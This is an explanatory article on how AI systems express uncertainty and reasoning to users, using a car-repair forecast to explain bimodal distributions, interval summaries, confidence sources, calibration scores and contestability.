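# How AI systems show users their uncertainty and reasoning, and whether users can challenge them

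## What a probabilistic answer says, and what seeing and challenging it mean

Many AI systems work with probabilities. A medical program estimates the chance that a patient has a disease, a logistics program estimates when a parcel will arrive, and a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, assigns a probability to each word it might write next. Users usually see only one figure, one range or a confidently worded sentence, sometimes with a passage of reasoning.

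Research on AI transparency long concentrated on explaining why a model produced its output. In *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2021) argued that this is too narrow, because a person can follow a model's reasons and still not know whether the model is wrong or lacks the information the task requires. The practical questions are therefore whether people judge an AI system's answers better when they see its uncertainty and reasoning, and whether they can get a wrong answer reconsidered.

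The question matters to ordinary chatbot users, many of whom now use chatbots even where mistakes can do serious harm. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used general-purpose chatbots for health information in the past year. The question also matters to professionals who take advice from an AI system, such as doctors reading a computed diagnosis, and to people whom a system scores, such as loan applicants, job candidates or prisoners being assessed for violence, who may never see the screen that shows the score.

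### A repair that takes 2 weeks or 10

Suppose that a car needs a new part and its owner asks an AI system how long the repair will take. If the workshop has the part in stock, the job takes about 2 weeks. If the workshop must order it, the job takes about 10. The system puts the chance that the part is in stock at 60%. Writing N(m, s²) for the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve with average m and standard deviation s, its full answer is

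0.6·N(2, 0.5²) + 0.4·N(10, 1²)

This is a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every range of repair times. Most repairs under the first curve take 1 to 3 weeks, and most under the second take 8 to 12. The distribution is bimodal, meaning it has two peaks with little probability between them. The chance of a repair lasting between 4 and 7 weeks is below one in a thousand.

The 60% itself comes from evidence. Suppose the workshop has this part on half of all days, and last week's stock list shows one left. If such a list is one and a half times as likely when the part is there today as when it is gone, the even odds become 3 to 2, which is 60%. Statisticians call the updated probabilities the posterior. To forecast the repair time, the system weights the forecast for each case by the posterior probability of that case. Bhatt and colleagues describe the same step for neural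 networks, where a vast number of possible settings of the network's internal weights replace the two states of the stockroom.

A prediction interval summarizes the distribution as a range that should contain the true value with a given probability. The 95% prediction interval for this repair, which leaves 2.5% on each side, runs from about 1.1 to 11.5 weeks. A confidence interval for an average shows uncertainty about the average rather than about a single repair. From the records of 100 such repairs, a statistician might put the average between 4.4 and 6.0 weeks. With 400 records, that range would narrow to between 4.8 and 5.6 weeks, but the next repair would still take about 2 weeks or about 10. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) gives the general rule that quadrupling a sample roughly halves the width of the confidence interval and barely changes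 the prediction interval.

Readers do confuse confidence intervals with prediction intervals. *Dispersion vs Disparity* (Holder and Xiong, 2022) reports an experiment by Hofman and colleagues in which people mistook 95% confidence intervals for prediction intervals, underestimated how much individual outcomes vary, and so overestimated the treatment's effect. The field's terminology doesn't help, since even Bhatt and colleagues call the error bars around a single prediction "confidence intervals".

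A confidence score is even shorter. It gives a single probability that an answer is right, as in "about 2 weeks, 60% confident". The owner cannot tell from it whether the other 40% lies at 3 weeks or at 10. The score alone also doesn't show the owner whether it is well calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match outcomes, so that answers scored 60% turn out right six times in ten.

### What a phone call would settle

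The spread in the repair forecast has two sources. The first is uncertainty about whether the part is in stock, which a phone call would settle. The second is variation in how long repairs take even when the part is in stock, for example because a bolt is seized or a mechanic is off sick. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic, or reducible, and the second aleatoric, or irreducible. The uncertainty in a fair coin flip is purely aleatoric. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) points out that no additional data or context would let a language model improve on 50% when predicting one.

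In the repair example, the total variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 15.9, and it divides exactly into the two parts. The gap between the two cases contributes 15.4, and the spread within them contributes only about 0.5. The phone call would therefore remove about 97% of the variance on average. An owner who sees only "1.1 to 11.5 weeks" can't tell this from the range.

The distinction matters in practice because different uncertainties call for different actions. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), an ambiguous request is a reason to ask the user what they meant, while a missing fact is a reason to look it up or hand the question to someone else. If the owner has two cars, the system should ask which one they mean, and if it does not know what is in stock, it should check the workshop's list.

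The line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is disputed. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that it breaks down once a system can hold a conversation. If the system has only the owner's first message, its uncertainty about the stockroom is irreducible. That uncertainty becomes reducible when the system can ask a follow-up question, and irreducible again when it stops asking. They also show that the standard definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other when a belief is split between two points, much as in the repair example. A system split between two opposite possibilities is as uncertain as it could be if epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between the remaining possibilities, but nearly certain if it means how many remain, since it has ruled out all but two. The two kinds have also been hard to measure separately. In one set of experiments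 they cite, estimates of each rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

For the stockroom, the ordinary meaning is clear enough, provided one says who could find out and how. Kirchhof and colleagues propose that chatbots do roughly that, telling the user what the possibilities are, why the system is unsure between them and what would settle the question. For the car, the answer would be "about 2 weeks if the workshop has the part, about 10 if it must order it; ring them to find out". Their work is a position paper, and they did not test the idea on readers. They also accept that a plain number is better when the recipient is another program.

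### What users see and what they can do

That sentence about the car combines an answer, its uncertainty and some reasoning, which a display can also show separately. The answer is "about 2 weeks". The uncertainty is the 60%, the interval or the second peak. The reasoning is the passage about last week's stock list and the usual length of such jobs. Chatbots most often give the answer with some reasoning and leave out the probability. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) observes that people can normally guess how sure the model is only from its wording. The reasoning also needs caution, because text that reads like deliberation may not record the computation that produced the answer.

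The user's first step is to understand the answer. The owner understands the forecast if she can say that a 5-week repair is very unlikely. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) gives working definitions of the next steps, checking and challenging, and applies them to what people typed to chatbots. A user checks an answer by asking for evidence, grounds or confirmation without offering a rival answer, as when the owner asks, "Where does the 60% come from?" A user challenges an answer by asserting an error or proposing a correction, as when she says, "The workshop told me this morning that it has the part."

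Of 368,644 replies to a claim that could be checked, 28.7% checked or challenged it. People chose to share or donate these conversations, and a language model labelled the replies, though a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the labels for checking and challenging. The count also misses anything done outside the chat, so an owner who rang the workshop would be counted as accepting the answer. The chatbots gave little help to users who wanted to check. Some 32% of their answers invoked research, experts or another authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The 32% is probably too high, because the word patterns used to find these appeals were right only about two times in three. After correcting for that, around sixteen answers still appealed to authority for every one that contained a web address.

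Challenging an answer involves more when a decision depends on it. Suppose an insurer pays for a hire car only if the predicted repair is shorter than 6 weeks, and it turns the owner down. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as giving the person concerned enough information to demand that the decision be revoked. Here, that information might be that the system used an old stock list. The paper separates contestability from recourse, which is advice on how to get a better decision next time (choose a workshop that keeps the part), and from justification, which concerns whether the insurer should be using the system on anyone. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) distinguishes between objections to a single output, to how the system arrived at it, and to the whole model.

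Contestability in the fuller sense is the practical ability to dispute an output and have it reconsidered. This requires more than information, because someone has to receive the objection and act on it. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of responses to an Australian government paper on AI ethics, found that most respondents were thinking of an appeal made after a decision. For such an appeal to work, people need to know that a decision was made, get an explanation that lets them identify grounds for appeal, and have a procedure they can use. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* separately lists information for understanding an output and information for challenging it. Legal rights to an explanation are a separate matter.

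### Trust and appropriate reliance

Users accept or reject most answers without disputing them, and it is easy to confuse trust with reliance when measuring this. Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain, while reliance is behaviour. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes how trust guides reliance when a machine is too complicated to understand fully. But trust can be high or low for reasons unrelated to whether a particular answer is right.

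Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI system's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. A display can increase users' trust without improving their judgement. Suppose a user who can't tell right answers from wrong ones sees 100 answers, half of which are right. If she accepts 60, she will on average accept 30 right answers and reject 20 wrong ones, making 50 correct decisions. If a more polished display persuades her to accept 80, she will on average accept 40 right answers and reject 10 wrong ones, which is still 50 correct decisions.

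With a more accurate system, the same increase in trust would have improved her score, still without making her any better at telling good advice from bad. This is why *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, argues that neither trust ratings nor simple agreement rates show whether reliance is appropriate. Twenty of the 22 experiments used some form of a better design, in which participants answer first alone and then again after seeing the advice. Researchers can then count how often people drop a wrong answer of their own for correct advice, and how often they keep a right answer against bad advice. Nearly all the participants were lay people or online crowd workers, though, so the method is stronger than the evidence about professionals.

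Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in language models' answers but not noticeably better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They showed 179 people answers with a long explanation, a short one, or a bare statement such as "I am not sure the answer is [B]", and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The probability that a randomly chosen right answer was rated higher than a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, where 0.5 is guessing. The models are now old. Few participants knew the subjects well enough to check an explanation against their own knowledge, but most people who ask a chatbot a question are in the same position. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) found that visible reasoning raised agreement even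 among people who knew that the AI lacked a key fact.

Trust can fall just as indiscriminately. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises earlier work in which hedged wording made users less confident and less willing to accept answers, without improving accuracy. In a study of 500 people by Zhou and colleagues, structured warnings about chatbots and health information lowered trust by a little under half a standard deviation compared with a generic disclaimer. Participants' confidence in deciding when to rely on a chatbot did not improve overall, though it rose among those who already knew more about AI. Participants reported this confidence themselves, so it is unclear whether their actual choices would have been better.

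## What is lost when a distribution becomes one number or one interval

The repair forecast gives a probability to every possible repair time, but a screen or chat message seldom has room for all of them, so the system or whoever designs its display has to choose a summary. Most of the usual summaries suit a distribution with one peak in the middle, and they fail in different ways when there are two peaks.

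### The average repair

The mean is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Here it is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 weeks, but only about 3 in 100,000 repairs would finish within a week of that. To do so, a repair with the part in stock would have to finish at least 4.4 standard deviations later than its 2-week mean, and a repair with an ordered part at least 3.8 standard deviations earlier than its 10-week mean. The 3 in 100,000 is the sum of those two probabilities, weighted by 0.6 and 0.4.

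Real data can also have two peaks. *The Bimodal Salaries of Law School Graduates*, a textbook figure from Macmillan, describes a 2010 New York Times report on the pay of US law graduates. Salaries clustered around $50,000 in public service and $160,000 at big firms. The mean was about $90,000, but very few graduates earned that amount.

Other single figures are at least realistic repair times. The median is about 2.5 weeks, meaning half of all repairs finish sooner, and the most likely value is about 2 weeks. But the owner wouldn't learn from either figure that four repairs in ten take about 10 weeks.

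Suppose she reads "5.2 weeks" and hires a replacement car for that long. If the part is in stock, she pays for about 3 weeks she doesn't need. If it isn't, she is about 5 weeks short. The right booking depends on how much worse it is for her to be without a car than to pay for an unneeded one. Between about 3.5 and 7 weeks, the chance that the repair is still going on stays at almost exactly 40%, so an extra week of hire in that stretch has about a 40% chance of being needed and a 60% chance of being wasted. It is worth booking only if a week without a car is more than one and a half times as bad for her as a wasted week of hire. If it is 1.4 times as bad, her best booking is about 3 weeks, and if it is 1.6 times as bad, a little over 8. No ratio makes 5.2 weeks clearly the best booking. An owner who knew about both cases could also ring the workshop, or hire for 3 weeks with an option to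 extend.

A single number is enough when the cost depends only on the average. An insurer that pays for a hire car during each repair expects to pay for 5.2 weeks per claim, whatever the shape of the distribution. If the claims are independent, the total for 1,000 of them will fall between about 4,950 and 5,450 weeks about 95% of the time. But if all the workshops depend on one supplier, they may all have the part or all lack it, and then the distribution of the insurer's total, like that of a single repair, has two peaks, near 2,000 and 10,000 weeks. A single number can also be enough for a yes-or-no question. If the owner only wants to know whether she will have the car back for a trip in 6 weeks, "60%" is a complete answer.

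### One range or two

Adding a range to the number does not necessarily help. Four common recipes give these results for the repair:

| Summary | Range in weeks | Total width | Probability inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ± 1.96 standard deviations | −2.6 to 13.0 | 15.6 | over 99.9% |
| Central 95% interval | 1.1 to 11.5 | 10.4 | 95% |
| Shortest single 95% interval | 1.0 to 11.3 | 10.3 | 95% |
| 95% highest-density region | 0.9 to 3.1 and 8.3 to 11.7 | 5.7 | 95% |

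The standard deviation is about 4.0 weeks (the square root of the variance, 15.9), so the recipe in the top row gives 5.2 ± 7.8 weeks. The lower end is −2.6 weeks, but a repair can't take negative time. The range within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean covers 95% of a bell curve, but this distribution isn't a bell curve.

The central 95% interval leaves out the shortest 2.5% of repairs and the longest 2.5%. Almost all the shortest repairs have the part in stock, so 2.5/60, or 4.2%, of in-stock repairs fall below the lower limit. On a bell curve, that puts the limit 1.73 standard deviations below the average, at 2 − 1.73 × 0.5 = 1.1 weeks. Likewise, 2.5/40, or 6.3%, of ordered-part repairs fall above the upper limit, which puts it 1.53 standard deviations above their average of 10, at 11.5 weeks. The interval is correct, since 95% of repairs fall inside it. But it includes the whole gap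 between the peaks, so an owner who sees only the two ends has no reason to suspect that a 5-week repair is nearly impossible.

A highest-density region leaves out the gap. O'Neill (2022), in *Computing highest density regions for continuous univariate distributions with known probability functions*, defines it as all the values at which the probability density, the height of the curve, reaches some cut-off, and proves that no smaller region holds as much probability. It can be found by lowering the cut-off from the top of the curve until the values where the curve is above it hold 95% of the probability. For the repair, the in-stock peak has a height of 0.48, the ordered-part peak has a height of 0.16, and the cut-off is about 0.038. The curve is above that height from 0.87 to 3.13 weeks and from 8.30 to 11.70 weeks. This region leaves out 2.4% of in-stock repairs and 8.9% of ordered-part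 repairs, which together are 5% of all repairs (0.6 × 2.4% + 0.4 × 8.9%).

Software can miss that a distribution has two peaks. O'Neill warns that some programs assume a particular shape and give wrong results for other shapes without alerting the user. A program that assumes one peak and searches for the shortest single interval would return 1.0 to 11.3 weeks, barely an improvement on the central interval. A 2014 post on the statistics blog Publishable Stuff shows highest-density intervals for six example distributions and says they work well for most but obviously not for the bimodal one. Better methods exist for systems that learn from data. *Conformal prediction* uses a model's past errors to set ranges that contain the true value at a chosen rate, and the version in *Highest Probability Density Conformal Regions* (2024) can return several separate intervals.

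The probability chosen for a highest-density region also matters. The ordered-part peak is so low that any region below about 52% leaves it out. The 50% region is a single range, 1.3 to 2.7 weeks, and an owner who saw only that range would be worse off than one who saw the central interval. The 95% region has two ranges, and each needs its own probability, about 59% for the short repairs and 36% for the long ones, because the range for long repairs is wider but less likely.

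### When a margin of error misleads

Bordley (2026) argues in *Combining an Odd (vs. an Even) Number of Forecasts with Fat-Tailed Forecast Error* that a point estimate with a margin of error describes a bell-shaped distribution but can mislead when the distribution is flat or has two peaks. Bordley also argues that several bell-shaped forecasts can combine into a distribution that isn't bell-shaped.

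*Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) reports that experts' single-figure forecasts vary widely and that the errors appear to have very fat tails, meaning that huge errors are far more common than on a normal curve. Bordley uses the Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but has tails so fat that an average of many draws is no more reliable than one draw.

Suppose one mechanic predicts that a repair will take 4 weeks and another predicts 8, their errors are independent, and each is more than a week out half the time. If nothing else is known, Bayesian combination multiplies the two error curves. With normal errors of equal spread, the product is always a single bell curve centred on 6 weeks. With Cauchy errors, it has peaks at about 4.3 and 7.7 weeks and a dip at 6, because one large error is more likely than two moderate ones. If a third mechanic predicts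 6 weeks, the product has only one peak, at 6.

In this setting, two forecasts produce two peaks once they are more than 2 weeks apart, while three evenly spaced forecasts keep a single peak until neighbours are about 3.5 weeks apart. Bordley likewise finds that when forecasts vary by an intermediate amount, the combination is bell-shaped only if the number of forecasts is odd, and a margin of error can then be informative. The odd-even rule depends on Cauchy errors, which are an extreme case, so counting the forecasters is a poor way to decide whether a margin of error is safe. Plotting the combined curve is more reliable and takes little effort.

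### Ways to show both peaks

The shortest display that keeps both peaks is a pair of named scenarios: "about 2 weeks if the part is in stock (60%), about 10 if not (40%)". It also shows the owner why the answer is split and therefore what to find out, as Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci proposed for chatbots. It omits the spread within each scenario, but giving a range for each can add that.

Someone has to identify the scenarios, which is the harder problem. A system may produce a two-peaked forecast without recording what distinguishes the peaks. Two causes can produce a single peak. For example, two equally likely bell curves of the same width combine into one peak when their averages are within two standard deviations of each other. There may also be a scenario that nobody listed, such as a supplier sending the wrong part.

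A program can compute a highest-density region from the curve alone, without any knowledge of causes. The full curve keeps more information but is easy to misread. The in-stock peak is only one and a half times as likely as the other, but it is three times as high because it is also narrower. Readers have to compare the areas under the peaks, but many will look at the heights.

Showing a set of sample outcomes lets users count outcomes instead of judging areas. Petek, Nabergoj and Štrumbelj (2025), in *A General Approach to Visualizing Uncertainty in Statistical Graphics*, describe the quantile dotplot, which divides a distribution into equally likely slices and draws a dot for each. With 20 dots, the owner would see 12 near 2 weeks and 8 near 10. Random draws are less dependable. A set of 20 would contain anywhere from 4 to 12 long repairs about 96% of the time, and a set of five would contain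 none about 8% of the time.

Petek and colleagues also show how much a set of random draws covers. With n draws, a new outcome is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 values, so it falls outside the range of the draws with probability 2/(n + 1). The range therefore covers (n − 1)/(n + 1) of outcomes on average, about 90% for 20 draws and 95% for 39. In the repair example, however, the range from the lowest dot to the highest includes the gap again, so a designer who joins the dots with a bar loses the advantage that separate dots have over an interval.

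For the car, the named scenarios are the best choice, because the system has information about the stockroom and the owner can call the workshop. When the cause is unknown, showing the dots or a labelled highest-density region is better than inventing an explanation for each peak. Experiments are needed to determine how well lay readers use any of these displays.

### The boxplot and the bixplot

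Professionals who chart their data can lose the second peak just as easily. A boxplot, one of the most common statistical graphics, has a box around the middle half of the data, a line at the median, and whiskers extending to more extreme values. For a large set of these repairs, the box would run from 1.9 to 9.7 weeks, with the median at 2.5. Almost no repairs end during much of that range, but the box would look the same if the repairs between 2.5 and 9.7 weeks were spread evenly.

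Montalcini and Rousseeuw (2026) point out in *The bixplot* that boxplots are designed for data with a single peak. A violin plot, which draws a smoothed density curve around a narrow boxplot, can show two peaks, but the box inside still gives the median and quartiles of the whole dataset. Their alternative, the bixplot, gives each group of values its own box and curve and marks every data point with a short line.

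The program first applies Hartigans' dip test, which measures how far the data are from the closest single-peaked distribution. If the test rejects a single peak at the 1% level, the program divides the data into groups that occupy separate stretches of the scale. It tries different numbers of groups and keeps the division in which values lie closest to their own group and furthest from the nearest other group. For the bill lengths of penguins from three Antarctic islands, the bixplot showed two groups on Dream Island and one on Biscoe Island. This difference was much harder to see in the violin plots.

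Montalcini and Rousseeuw present the bixplot as a tool for exploring data rather than for proving that groups exist. By default it doesn't look for groups in fewer than 30 values, so 20 sampled repair times would get a single box. The number of groups it finds can also differ from the number of causes. In measurements of three iris species, it found one group in sepal length, two in petal length and three in petal width.

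An older remedy draws highest-density regions in place of the box. The documentation of Rob Hyndman's *weird* package compares this kind of plot with an ordinary boxplot of eruption times at the Old Faithful geyser, and only the highest-density version shows the two peaks. That version shades the 50% region dark and a larger region light. On the repair data, the dark shading would cover only the short repairs, and the light shading would cover the long ones.

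### Twelve answers against eight

Reports of a language model's answers can leave out rival answers in much the same way. A model usually picks each word at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so the same question can produce different answers. If a program runs a question through a model 20 times, gets answer A 12 times and answer B 8 times, and reports "A, 60% confident", the user never learns about B. She would see the same message if the other eight answers had all been different. When B is the only rival, she can look for evidence that separates it from A, but with eight weak rivals she has no obvious place to start.

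The 60% is also only an estimate from 20 samples. The model's long-run share of A answers could plausibly be from about 39% to 78%, so B might be its more common answer.

In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) measured how often a single answer hides others. They put 1,500 factual questions to Qwen2.5 72B, a language model released in 2024, and compared repeated samples with its default answer, which takes the most probable word at each step. For 46% of the questions, the samples contained answers with different meanings but the default answer gave only one. When asked to reason about the possibilities and then summarize them, the model had the opposite problem on 36% of the questions, offering several answers although its samples all agreed.

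When Kirchhof and colleagues drew 20 answers from a model and had it summarize them, the summary reflected the spread of the model's answers more faithfully than its default answer did for 15 of the 16 models in their main comparison. On one set of questions, 76.0% of the summaries included the true answer, compared with 71.3% of default answers. Part of that gain comes from naming more possibilities, which gives a summary more chances to include the right one. The summaries were also about twice as long as the default answers and took almost three times as long to produce.

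Repeated sampling helps only if the model still produces the rival answer, and training can stop it from doing so. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the common practice of rewarding a model with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If A is right 60% of the time and B 40%, a model that always answers A earns 0.6 on average, while one that answers A and B in those proportions earns 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Training therefore pushes the model towards always answering A, and 20 samples might then all be A.

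Puri and colleagues instead trained a small model to list several different answers in one response, rewarding it for each correct one. On medical cases with incomplete information, its lists of three contained 0.79 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.62 in three separate answers from a conventionally trained model. But the first diagnosis on its list was right less often than a single answer from the conventional model (42% versus 50%). Another version attached a confidence to each answer, in one example listing tuberculosis at 40%, and pneumonia and bronchitis at 30% each.

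A prompt can produce a similar list without retraining the model. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) uses a prompt that asks for fewer than five possible answers, with confidences that add up to 100%, and requires "None of the above" as an option. That option covers answers the model did not list, while naming only two scenarios for a car repair leaves them out. A list from this prompt would still show B, but its percentages might be wrong.

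## Where an AI system's stated confidence comes from, and how its calibration is measured

The system could have produced the 60% in the repair forecast in several ways. A system can calculate a percentage from the probabilities that a language model computes as it writes, ask the model to state one, or count how often its answers to the same question agree. It can also use the model's past errors to set the width of a range. These methods often give different figures for the same question, and only comparing the figures with outcomes can show which to believe.

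### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose a program sends a model the question "Does the workshop have the part?" and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.57, "no" 0.38 and all other tokens combined 0.05. The program can ignore the other tokens and rescale "yes" and "no" to 60% and 40%.

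Numerical answers work similarly. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, estimation questions that required a whole number as the answer. They took the most probable first tokens and added the numbers to a set, starting with the most probable, until the set's total probability reached a target such as 95%. For the car, such a set could consist of 1 to 3 weeks and 8 to 12 weeks. But Epstein and colleagues scored each set as a single range from its lowest number to its highest, so the car's range would be 1 to 12 weeks, including the 4 to 7 weeks the set left out.

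A token probability applies to a particular wording, not to the fact it expresses, so in a free-form answer "two weeks", "a fortnight" and "14 days" split the probability of a single answer. Models that reason before answering add another difficulty, because their reasoning may have made any other word unlikely by the time they write "yes".

Many developers can't get a model's token probabilities. When *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) tested OpenAI's Astra model, the provider's interface rejected the request for them, leaving only the confidence the model stated in words.

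Some newer products return only probabilities. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, describes Jev, which the company TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. Jev reads a text and a question. It answers a yes-or-no question with one number between 0 and 1, and a multiple-choice question with a probability for every option. For the car, it could return 60% for "in stock" and 40% for "must order", so the owner would see both possibilities. Rao (2026), in *Decision models like Jev don’t explain their answers*, notes that Cloudflare and OpenAI now offer similar "decision models". They are fast because they don't generate text, so the owner would get the probabilities without any reasons for them.

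### Asking the model for a number

Anyone can ask a chatbot how sure it is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a request to each multiple-choice question for a whole number from 0 to 100, explaining that 100 means certainty and 25 means a random guess among four options. This method works with any model, but the model generates the number as text, and the number need not obey the rules of probability.

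*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) measured models' confidence in each of four options. Only one could be right, so the four figures should have added up to 100%. When each option appeared in the user's message, the average total was between 135% and 243%, depending on the method used to measure confidence. When each appeared as the model's own answer, the average total rose to between 198% and 315%.

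A program that asked about the two repair times separately might therefore get 80% for 2 weeks and 70% for 10 weeks, a total of 150%. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) adjusted such figures by dividing each by their sum, which here would give 53% and 47%. The adjusted figures add up to 100%, but they may still not reflect what is in the stockroom.

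### Counting repeated answers

Sampling the same question many times gives a percentage without asking the model to state one, as in the earlier case of 12 answers for A and 8 for B. Entropy, another common summary of the samples, also reflects how the other answers are spread. It equals −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of samples giving each answer, and it is zero when all the samples agree. It is 0.67 for 12 As and 8 Bs, but 1.50 if the 8 other answers all differ from one another. A program first has to group answers that mean the same thing, such as "a fortnight" and "2 weeks".

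For numerical answers, Epstein and colleagues describe turning a model's sampled answers into a range by cutting off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. This requires running the model many times for every question, and agreement among the answers shows only that the model is consistent, because a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it every time.

The frequencies can also be wrong because language models aren't reliable random samplers. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) improved sampling in 12 models by training them on artificial mathematical distributions, and the gains carried over to distributions they had not seen and to ordinary language. A model with this training could follow an instruction to answer "2 weeks" 60% of the time, but it could still be wrong about the chance that the part is in stock.

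### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction starts from any forecast, however poor, and uses past errors to correct its ranges. The version that Epstein and colleagues used has four steps:

1. Collect n past cases that played no part in building the forecast, each with a stated range from L to U and a true value y.
2. Give each case the score s = max(L − y, y − U). This is the distance by which the true value missed the range, and it is negative if the value fell inside.
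3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where 1 − α is the desired coverage and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q.
4. For a new case, replace the range L to U with L − q to U + q.

Suppose a system has forecast 19 past repairs and the target is 90%, so k is 18. If the 18th smallest score, q, is 2 weeks, a new range of 3 to 5 weeks becomes 1 to 7 weeks. If the system's past ranges had been too wide, q would be negative and the correction would narrow new ranges.

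The corrected range contains the true value with a probability of at least 1 − α. When the new repair's score is ranked with the other 19, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. It therefore has at least an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 smallest, in which case the true time falls inside the corrected range. The guarantee does not require the data to follow a bell curve or the model to be accurate.

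The method requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. If the workshop's supplier closes after the 19 repairs, the new repair comes from a different situation and the guarantee no longer holds. The method also needs at least 19 old cases for a 95% target. With fewer, k exceeds n, and the only range with the guarantee is infinitely wide.

Stretching a single range can't produce two separate ranges, but a different score can if the system gives a full density curve for each repair. The score is minus the height of the curve at the true repair time, so a low score means the forecast gave that time a high density. With 99 past repairs and a 95% target, k is 95, and the new region consists of all times at which the curve is at least as high as the 95th highest density recorded at a true repair time.

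If that density were 0.038, the region for the car would be 0.9 to 3.1 weeks and 8.3 to 11.7 weeks, the same two ranges as in the highest-density region. But an ordinary highest-density region holds 95% of repairs only if the curve is right, while the conformal cut-off is set using past repairs. If the system's peaks had been too narrow in the past, more repairs would have ended where the curve was low, so the conformal cut-off would drop and both ranges would widen.

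### Scoring a percentage

A reliability diagram groups answers by their stated confidence and plots the share of correct answers in each group against the group's average confidence. For a well-calibrated system, the points lie on the diagonal. If a system gives ten answers at 90% confidence and seven are right, that group's point lies 20 percentage points below the diagonal.

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, weighting each group by its size:

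ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in group b − average confidence in group b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in the group and N is the total number of answers. For the ten answers, the ECE is 0.20. If the system also gives ten more answers at 60% confidence and six are right, the ECE falls to 0.10.

The measure depends on how the tester groups the answers, and small groups are noisy. If a perfectly calibrated system gave ten answers at 90% confidence, it would still have about a 7% chance of getting seven or fewer right. More seriously, a low ECE doesn't mean the percentages are useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the overall accuracy, produces an ECE of zero without separating right answers from wrong ones. The workshop has the part on half of all days,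 so a system that always stated 50% would be as well calibrated as one that rang the workshop to check and then stated 0% or 100%.

The Brier score separates those two systems. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower scores are better. Always stating 50% scores 0.25, and ringing the workshop to learn each answer scores 0, the best possible. Seven of the ten answers stated at 90% were right, so together they score (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.25. If the system had stated 70% for them, they would have scored 0.21, so its overconfidence made its score 0.04 worse.

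The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually holds. If the system assigns a probability of 0.6 to the part being in stock, stating p gives an expected score of 0.6(1 − p)² + 0.4p², which is lowest, and therefore best, at p = 0.6, where it is 0.24. Stating 100% would raise it to 0.40.

The logarithmic score, or log loss, is also proper. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The ten answers average 0.76 at a stated 90% and would average 0.61 at 70%. The logarithmic score penalizes false certainty much more than the Brier score does, because a single wrong answer stated at 100% makes the average infinite.

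### Scoring a range or a whole forecast

For ranges, the simplest check is coverage, the share of cases in which the true value lies between L and U. The bell curve with the same mean and spread as the repair forecast gives a "95%" interval of −2.6 to 13.0 weeks, which covers about 99.95% of outcomes. The central interval of 1.1 to 11.5 weeks covers exactly 95% but includes the gap, so an interval can have correct coverage without being informative. A system could also reach 95% coverage by answering "0 to 100 weeks" 19 times out of 20 and "exactly 50 weeks" the other time.

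The statistician Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues define the aim of forecasting as maximizing sharpness subject to calibration. Among forecasts whose probabilities match outcomes, the best is the sharpest, meaning the one that concentrates its probability most. Sharpness alone doesn't make a forecast good, because a confident wrong forecast is also sharp.

The interval score, also called the Winkler score, combines the two requirements. It is the width of the range plus a penalty for a miss:

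S = (U − L) + (2/α) × (distance by which the true value falls outside)

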